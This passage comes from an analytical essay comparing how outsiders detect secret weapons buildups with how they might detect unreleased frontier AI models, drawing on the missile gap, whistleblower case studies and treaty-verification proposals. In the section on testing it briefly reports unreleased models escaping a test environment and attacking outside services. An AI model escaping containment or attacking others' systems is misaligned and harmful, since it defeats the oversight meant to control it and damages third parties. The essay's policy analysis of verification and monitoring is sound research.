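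The European Union's rules also focus on products. Under its AI Act, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks once a general-purpose model reaches 10²⁵ training calculations, or once the provider knows that it will. In principle, this could alert officials before the model is on sale. The Commission published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give the EU's AI Office a detailed risk report by the time they put a model on the European market, with limited allowance for delay. They need to publish a summary only if it would help assess or reduce the risks.

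An introductory passage of the Act suggests that a model does not count as on the market if a company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, and the model does not affect people's rights. A lawyer could argue that a model which writes much of the code for the next product is essential to that product. Until this is settled, a company has some room to treat its best research model as exempt.

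Under both sets of rules, some officials may learn about an unreleased model while journalists and independent analysts do not, as happened with the classified assessments of Iraq's aluminium tubes.

### Waiting for a whistleblower

Employees could fill the gap. Many of them know about unreleased models, since Anthropic gives some of these to most of its staff. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines how whistleblowing has worked elsewhere. Its 30 cases were drawn at random from lists of well-known whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group. They run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. The researchers spent 1.5 to 3 hours on most cases, using interviews and press reports.

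At least 90% of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation they exposed. Half first complained to somebody inside it, but at least 83% eventually complained to somebody outside. Employers or others retaliated against 17 to 20 of the whistleblowers (57% to 67%), a range that reflects cases with missing information. The most common forms of retaliation were harassment and unfair dismissal, and four people received death threats.

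In the 19 cases where the wrongdoing was continuous and had a known end, it lasted a median of about three years and a mean of about seven. At least two-thirds of the people who spoke up made their first report within a year of discovering the problem. The total duration also includes the time before anyone noticed and the time the complaint took to have an effect.

The sample includes only whistleblowers who succeeded, so it can't show how often employees knew of something and kept quiet, or complained and got nowhere. The typical figure of three years could also be too low, because it leaves out wrongdoing that nobody has exposed, whose duration is unknown. The retaliation figure could be too high, because a sacked engineer is more newsworthy than one who kept the job, or too low, because people who expected the harshest treatment may never have spoken.

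AI companies move much faster than this. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Mythos in April and Fable 5 in June, or one important model every two months. At that pace, it would release 18 in three years. Even if an employee complained after one year, the company would have released six more models by then, and the complaint might at first reach only a manager.

Some leaks are much quicker. The Project Maven leak took about a week, but Google's employees were angry about a specific military contract. An employee who sees research going twice as fast may see nothing wrong, and may well be proud of it.

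The legal protection is also narrow. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, and it covers reports to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, but not to journalists. A researcher on another team who noticed the acceleration would have to rely on general employment law.

Beri and Baker recommend a dedicated office for AI whistleblowers, with anonymous reporting and a reward set as a share of the fine. American financial regulators pay 10% to 30%. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, so the same share would be at most $100,000 to $300,000. That might not persuade many people in an industry where, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Meta has offered signing bonuses of $100 million. Beri and Baker suggest a higher percentage for AI unless the fines are large enough to make up the difference.

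Such an office would also have to sort good tips from bad ones quickly. The US Securities and Exchange Commission received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and made awards to 47 whistleblowers, about one for every 530 tips. Many of the other tips may have been true but too minor or too vague to use. If an AI office took a year to review a similar number, a model could be several generations old by the time anyone read the tip about it.

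## What the cases show about official statements and about arms compared with software

Outsiders were usually right that a buildup existed but were least reliable about its size. The table lists the first substantially correct public report in each case, except for Iraq, where the report was wrong. Two of the eight cases have two rows because each involved two programmes.

| Case | First report | Existence | Size | Purpose | Lead time | What the builder said |
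|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany's forbidden forces | Voigt, December 1926 | right | soon overstated by Scheidemann | right | 8 years 3 months | declined to answer, then admitted past work with Junkers |
| German air force | Mandel, November 1933 | right | too high | right | 16 months | denied it, then claimed parity with Britain |
| Soviet biological weapons | Possev, January 1980 | right | deaths about 15 times too high | broadly right | 12 years | blamed bad meat and denied having weapons |
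| Iran | exile group, August 2002 | right | not given | partly wrong | nearly 6 months | said it was for power stations |
| Iraq | New York Times, September 2002 | wrong | – | wrong | none (false alarm) | denied it, truthfully |
| China's silo fields | Lewis and Eveleth, June 2021 | right | silos right, missiles uncertain | unknown | over 4 years, or still running | "not aware" of the situation |
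| Smuggled AI chips | newspaper reporters, 2024 | right | still uncertain | mostly unknown | no disclosure yet | nothing |
| Google and Project Maven | Conger and Cameron, March 2018 | right | not given | disputed | close to zero | confirmed it, for "non-offensive uses only" |
| Lavender | Abraham, April 2024 | right | not confirmed | disputed | close to zero | confirmed a database, denied it was a target list |
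| Claude Mythos | Fortune, March 2026 | right | – | right | zero | confirmed it |

The lead times partly measure how long the builder took to confirm a report, so they may overstate how much better outsiders do with arms than with software. China's silence has added years to the figure for its silos, while Google's figure is close to zero because the company confirmed the story the same day. A fairer measure is how long the work had been going on before the first report. That was nearly five years for Junkers' Russian factories, about eight for the expanded Soviet programme, about two for Natanz, fifteen months for the first silo field and at most eleven months for Google's part in Maven. By this measure, outsiders did no worse with software. But the software reports depended on insiders or an accident, and nobody can count the projects that never leaked.

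### Boasts, denials, declarations and admissions

Boasts usually overstated what the builder had at the time. Hitler claimed to have matched Britain in the air when Germany had at most a third as many aircraft. Khazna said its steelwork in Ajman was finished months before it was, and Z.ai probably had far fewer chips than its claim of a 1 GW data centre implied. Anthropic's unpublished draft about Mythos is the main exception, since the company's later behaviour supported its claims.

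Denials were almost useless as evidence. According to the Soviet foreign minister's notes in 1990, his country had no biological weapons, and in 2002 Iraq declared that it had no banned weapons. The Soviet denial was false and the Iraqi one was true on its central point, but a listener could not have told which was true from the wording.

Formal declarations misled mainly through what they left out. The 1987 Soviet declaration listed five real laboratories but omitted Biopreparat's institutes. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said its research speed-up was "not yet" a factor of two but did not say how close it was. Declarations were still more useful than plain denials because they contained places, quantities and dates that others could check.

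The most reliable official statements were admissions that went against the government's own interest, and they usually came late. Thirteen years after the Sverdlovsk deaths, Boris Yeltsin blamed them on military work. Two German ministries confirmed in court what Kreiser had written about the secret air force, more than two and a half years after his article appeared.

### Khrushchev's missiles, 1957 to 1961

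Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, made a bigger boast than any of these, and American intelligence took years to disprove it. In August 1957 the Soviet news agency truthfully announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and that autumn the Soviet Union launched the first two satellites. Khrushchev then bragged that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", as the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* recounts. On 5 February 1959 he announced that his country had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles".

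Some American analysts believed him. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 2011), a CIA history, describes how the agency asked its radio propaganda specialists to study Moscow's rocket claims. A CIA paper that June accepted mass production as fact.

The high estimates that followed the boasts also rested on missile tests. Soviet engineers kept testing their first ICBM, the SS-6, and analysts reasonably assumed that the military would deploy it. In August 1959 a panel of outside experts found that there had been only 15 tests since the previous November, not the 20 to 30 it had expected. The panel concluded that the programme was moving at a "deliberate" pace and was not a crash effort. Even so, it thought that the Soviet Union could have as many as 400 to 500 missiles ready by late 1962.

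The agencies approved a forecast in February 1960. Parkinson and Potter compare it with the number of launchers that later analysis established.

| | Most agencies | Air Force | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | 4 |
| Mid-1961 | 140 to 200 | 185 | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 250 to 350 | 385 | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 350 to 450 | 640 | 91 |

The main forecast for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high, and there were already good reasons to doubt it. By April 1960 analysts had examined about 95 suspected launch sites but could confirm only the test range at Tyuratam. They rated none of the others even "probable".

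The agencies could explain the missing launch sites, because American spy planes had not photographed large parts of the Soviet Union, but the lack of any other trace was much harder to explain. Roland Inlow, who ran the CIA branch that studied missiles, estimated that a force of 500 would need up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories, and nobody had seen signs of an effort on that scale. The Air Force concluded that the searchers were missing the evidence, but by that reasoning no failed search could ever have counted against a large Soviet force.

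The public argument was even more confused. The United States never had fewer ICBMs deployed than the Soviet Union during the supposed missile gap, according to the Arms Control Association. But until January 1960 the Defense Department gave Congress figures for what the Soviet Union could build rather than what it probably would build. Senator John F. Kennedy, who was running for president that year, warned that the Soviet Union would be ahead in missiles in the early 1960s.

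Better evidence arrived in 1961. That spring, Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence spying for the United States and Britain, reported that the missile gap was a hoax. He said Khrushchev wanted to create the impression of a tremendous programme when hardly any existed. Parkinson and Potter note that his word alone was not enough to settle the matter. Analysts then identified two ICBM complexes in satellite photographs taken in June and July, and learned what a real one looked like. Many of the places they had suspected turned out to have none.

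On 21 September the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, though the Air Force dissented and put the number at about 50. The agencies wrote in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), reproduced by the Office of the Historian, that Soviet propaganda had "assiduously cultivated an image of great ICBM strength". Their new estimate was still too high, but their forecast of 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963 was about right.

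Four days later the columnist Joseph Alsop, who had done much to promote the idea of a missile gap, published the main finding. Newspaper readers therefore got the correction from leaks and official figures, as they had much of the alarm, and could not independently check either.

The Soviet Union had so few ICBMs because the SS-6 was a poor weapon. It was huge, needed elaborate launch facilities, and could not stay fueled for long. Soviet leaders apparently decided to deploy only a handful and wait for a smaller missile. Meanwhile, they had built some 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of NATO countries in Europe. Khrushchev was exaggerating the ICBM force while the medium-range force was growing fast.

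When his son asked why he made these claims, Khrushchev replied that the number of missiles did not matter much and that "the important thing was that Americans believed in our power." *Strategic Power and Soviet Foreign Policy* (Horelick and Rush, 1965), an early RAND study, likewise treated the claims as an attempt to deceive the West for political advantage.

### When a statement carries information

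In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explained why such statements are so hard to use. War harms both sides, so there should nearly always be some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. Fearon began by asking why governments sometimes fail to find it.

Suppose two states are quarrelling over $100, and a war would cost each of them $20. If both think the odds are even, each expects a war to leave it with $30, which is $50 minus the $20 cost. Any division that gives each more than $30 is better for both than fighting. But if each is certain it would win, each expects $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy them both.

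Fearon argued that states often can't solve this problem by telling each other what they know about their own forces, because each has reasons to mislead the other. A state may exaggerate its strength to deter an attack or win concessions, or hide it to avoid alarming others, keep the advantage of surprise or avoid looking like the aggressor. Nazi Germany both exaggerated and hid its strength within two years.

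He next considers statements that a state can make without expense or risk. If a rival would demand less from any state that claimed to be strong, weak states would make the claim as well as strong ones. The rival knows this, so it learns nothing from the claim, which has a likelihood ratio of 1, and makes the same demand whatever it hears.

A statement is informative when making it brings burdens or risks that a weaker or less determined state would not accept. Fearon's examples include mobilising troops, signing an alliance and making a public commitment that voters would punish a leader for breaking. Words alone can also be informative if the two sides deal with each other often enough for a reputation to be worth protecting.

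Before Japan and Russia went to war in 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win. Japan's chief of staff, who had much better intelligence, put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked immediately. Russia might have compromised if it had known this, but it had no reason to believe Japan without evidence, and explaining how Japan meant to win would have ruined the plan. Those who build in secret often have the same difficulty, since the evidence that would make them believable is what they want to hide. Anthropic's redactions in the METR report are a commercial example.

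Fearon's argument suggests that a statement deserves more weight from outside observers if making it falsely would harm the speaker, if somebody can check it, or if it goes against the speaker's interest. The last two are closely related to the first, because a speaker who expects a check risks exposure, and one who makes a damaging admission suffers the damage immediately.

### Which cases fit, and which do not

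Most of the cases fit this rule. Hitler's and Khrushchev's boasts were easy to make and false. Iraq's general denial was also easy to make, but Iraq backed its claim that the aluminium tubes were for rockets with a factory, drawings and old tubes that inspectors could examine, and that claim was true. The Soviet declaration of 1987 looked formal, but the treaty provided for no inspections, so the Soviet Union risked little by giving a false picture of its laboratories' purpose. Anthropic gave up some business by restricting what customers could do with its new model, and that restriction was better evidence of the model's power than the draft announcement.

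Khazna's claim about its steelwork appears to have been wrong, even though anyone could check it with a satellite image. The possibility of a check keeps speakers honest only if they expect someone to do it and would suffer if it proved them wrong. Otherwise an observer has to check the statement before giving it any extra weight.

*Mein Kampf* is a more interesting exception. It was easy to write, impossible to check and not clearly against Hitler's interest, yet it was a better guide to his purpose than anything he told foreign diplomats. Fearon's reasoning can explain this, because statements are less reliable when the speaker is trying to influence the listener, and Hitler was writing mainly for Germans who might follow him. The same applies to Lockheed's advertisement for satellite engineers and to the Chinese army's tenders, since an employer or buyer who misdescribes the job will get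 the wrong engineers or the wrong software. Observers should therefore also consider a fourth thing, whether a statement was meant for somebody else.

Bad consequences also don't deter a speaker who doesn't foresee them. Hitler claimed parity even though this pushed Britain to rearm faster, which was bad for Germany.

Finally, an outsider can easily misjudge a speaker's interest. A German official's remarks to the British air attaché in 1933 looked like a damaging slip, but the attaché suspected that Berlin had staged them. Two years later, the British foreign secretary overlooked Germany's motives for exaggerating. Anthropic's interest was also unclear when, three months after writing "not yet" in its risk report, it told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. The admission triggered the company's safety commitments, but it could also have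 attracted buyers for its shares.

### Arms and software, stage by stage

Outsiders who distrust a builder's statements need evidence that the builder does not control. Weapons programmes and software projects leave different amounts of this evidence at each stage.

| Stage | Arms | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Money | budgets, company accounts, unexplained loans | tenders for small contracts; research costs mixed with ordinary business |
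| Materials | orders for special metals and parts | chip sales and customs records; nothing for a new algorithm |
| Sites | satellite images of silos, factories and digging | satellite images of data centres, but not of what runs in them |
| People | defectors, diplomats, former employees | employees and officers, often the only source |
| Testing | launches, explosions, accidents | test scores that the developer keeps |
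| Use | weapons on display or in the field, damage | damage, but rarely the software's part in it |

The difference between arms and software may be greatest in testing. American analysts could count Soviet missile launches even when they could not find a single missile ready for war. Accidents helped them too. In October 1960 a new missile exploded on its launch pad at Tyuratam. The Soviet press never reported the explosion, but Moscow Radio announced that the commander of the missile forces, Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, had died in an air crash. Analysts noticed that, starting the day after the explosion, an unusual number of aircraft had flown to the test range. The range then went quiet for three months, and secret sources later described an explosion that had killed or injured hundreds of people.

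A company normally tests a new model on computers it already has, where outsiders can't watch. But the Institute for Progress, an American policy research group, describes how unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An attack like this leaves evidence on other people's machines, though it reveals an unreleased model only when something has gone badly wrong.

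Arms programmes also allow observers to compare one stage with another. Iraq seemed to be buying centrifuge rotors, but not the bearings to go with them. Khrushchev claimed mass production, but there was no large construction workforce. With software, observers often have one kind of source and nothing to compare it with. Six officers told Abraham how the military used Lavender, but no photograph or purchase record could have shown whether an officer spent 20 seconds or 20 minutes on a name.

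However, how easily outsiders can detect a buildup depends less on whether it involves arms or software than on how closely the military version of the technology resembles the civilian one. Soviet biological weapons were nearly as hard to recognise as software, while AI chips are as easy to count as many weapons.

### A silo, a data centre and a model

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe developed a theory that uses two variables to explain why some dual-use technologies have been easier to limit by treaty than others.

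The first, called distinguishability, is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, whether civilian and military developers follow the same path, how each side deploys it, and how quickly a civilian version can become a military one. When military and civilian uses look alike, governments need more monitoring to catch cheating.

Integration, the other variable, is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. It affects how dangerous monitoring is to the country that allows it. Inspectors at an isolated missile base learn about missiles, but those examining a widely used technology may also learn about other weapons or steal trade secrets.

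Arms control is easiest when a technology has few uses and its military versions are easy to tell from civilian ones. It is hardest when the two look the same and the technology is widespread, because governments then need intrusive inspections that they have strong reasons to refuse. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone". They examined 24 military technologies and found only one agreement in that zone, the unverified Biological Weapons Convention.

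Long-range rockets show how military and civilian uses of a technology can become easier to tell apart. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because Soviet space rockets used the same boosters and launch facilities as ICBMs. By the early 1970s ICBMs were going into silos, while space rockets still stood on large open launch pads. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries reached their first agreements limiting ICBMs. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that politics and better satellites also mattered.

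Missile silos have high distinguishability, as researchers needed only a few sharp images to tell China's silo fields from wind farms. They also have low integration, because they have no other important use.

A large data centre is fairly easy to recognise, but the same chips can serve an army or a school, so distinguishability is low. Integration is also high, so an inspector who could see everything the chips were doing might see the private data of thousands of customers.

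An AI model is even harder for outside observers to monitor. The same model can translate a recipe or an intercepted message, and a user can change its purpose by typing a new instruction. It can also be copied to another computer, so observers have no fixed location to watch.

Vaynman and Volpe conclude that AI falls in the dead zone, and that governments may do better to limit harmful behaviour than to limit what others possess. They acknowledge that a violation would then become visible only after the damage is done.

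Their theory is about agreements between governments, but distinguishability matters to outsiders in the same way. Integration affects outsiders indirectly, because if it leads a government to refuse inspectors, journalists and analysts have to work without the inspectors' findings.

The prediction about AI is less certain than the historical results. Vaynman and Volpe deliberately excluded components such as microprocessors from their data, so they have no case that closely resembles an AI chip. Nuclear technology might be a better comparison than drones or cyber weapons. Civilian and military nuclear plants are hard to tell apart, but governments accepted inspections because a visit to a reactor reveals little about the rest of a country's forces. Governments might tolerate chip counts for the same reason, even if they would not let inspectors look closely at what the chips are computing.

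### What monitoring could find

Recent proposals for verifying AI agreements rely heavily on that possibility. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would stop the development of AI far more capable than humans. It argues that governments could verify limits on training because the most advanced models need thousands of expensive, specialised chips.

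Their treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². It would also forbid keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000. To find existing chips, governments would combine sales records, compulsory reports, electricity use, inspections, whistleblowers and their own intelligence.

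*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also recommends tracking the chips from the factory rather than trying to spot secret data centres. Few companies make the chips, while better software increasingly lets several smaller data centres work together as one.

The RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends overlapping methods, so that one can catch what another misses. It proposes six layers:

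- security features built into the chips
- devices that record the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use
- protected channels for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

It concludes that governments could eventually become confident that nobody was hiding an AI project that uses thousands of chips for months. The three technical layers still need years of research or new equipment, and a determined state could probably evade them today. The three that depend on people could start much sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work.

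The layers that depend on people may also fail together, which is the objection Katz raised about hidden missiles. Suppose, with invented numbers, that whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work each miss half of all hidden projects. If their failures are independent, one project in eight escapes all three. But all three could miss the same projects, because those projects have small and loyal teams, and then half would escape.

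Most of these methods would also be unavailable to outside observers. Journalists and independent analysts cannot attach sensors to someone else's chips or summon staff for interviews. They rely on satellite images, open sources and leaks from insiders. The RAND paper treats the first two as less robust supplements. Even governments need better methods. In 2026 the Institute for Progress recommended that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor foreign AI computing power without the other country's cooperation, and that government and industry build a fully verifiable data centre as a trial.

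AI research is much harder to detect than a large training run. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study of the technical innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had produced about half of these innovations with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or around 10²¹ calculations. That much computation is a tenth of the level at which the proposed treaty would begin monitoring and a thousandth of the level it would ban. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size, and thinks AI research looks harder to detect than past secret weapons programmes.

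Even with a clever idea, a developer still needs a great deal of computing power to train a powerful model at the largest scale. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers have to test the promising ones on more chips. Some of the most important innovations bring much of their benefit only at large scale. Scher accepts that these larger tests would make the work easier to detect.

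But better algorithms also reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. Scher and colleagues concede that a model trained at their proposed limit in a few years could be much more capable than one trained at the same limit today. A hidden research group could therefore make progress that outsiders would not see until somebody used it in a large training run, and that run might be smaller than observers expected. So the draft treaty restricts some research as well as chips. Large training runs remain the best target for outside detection, but a limit on their size would have to fall over time to remain as effective.

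Investigators would depend mostly on people to find the research itself. Scher lists 28 possible measures, and those for secret projects include rewards for whistleblowers, interviews, search warrants and sting operations. Researchers keep notes, and some publish their results or talk about them at events. Perhaps only tens of thousands of people can advance the most capable models, so governments could at least know whom to ask.

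That advantage may not last if AI systems take over most of the research, because a secret project would then have fewer people who could reveal it. Inspectors could monitor AI systems more closely than human researchers, and with fewer privacy objections, but they would first have to find the computers.
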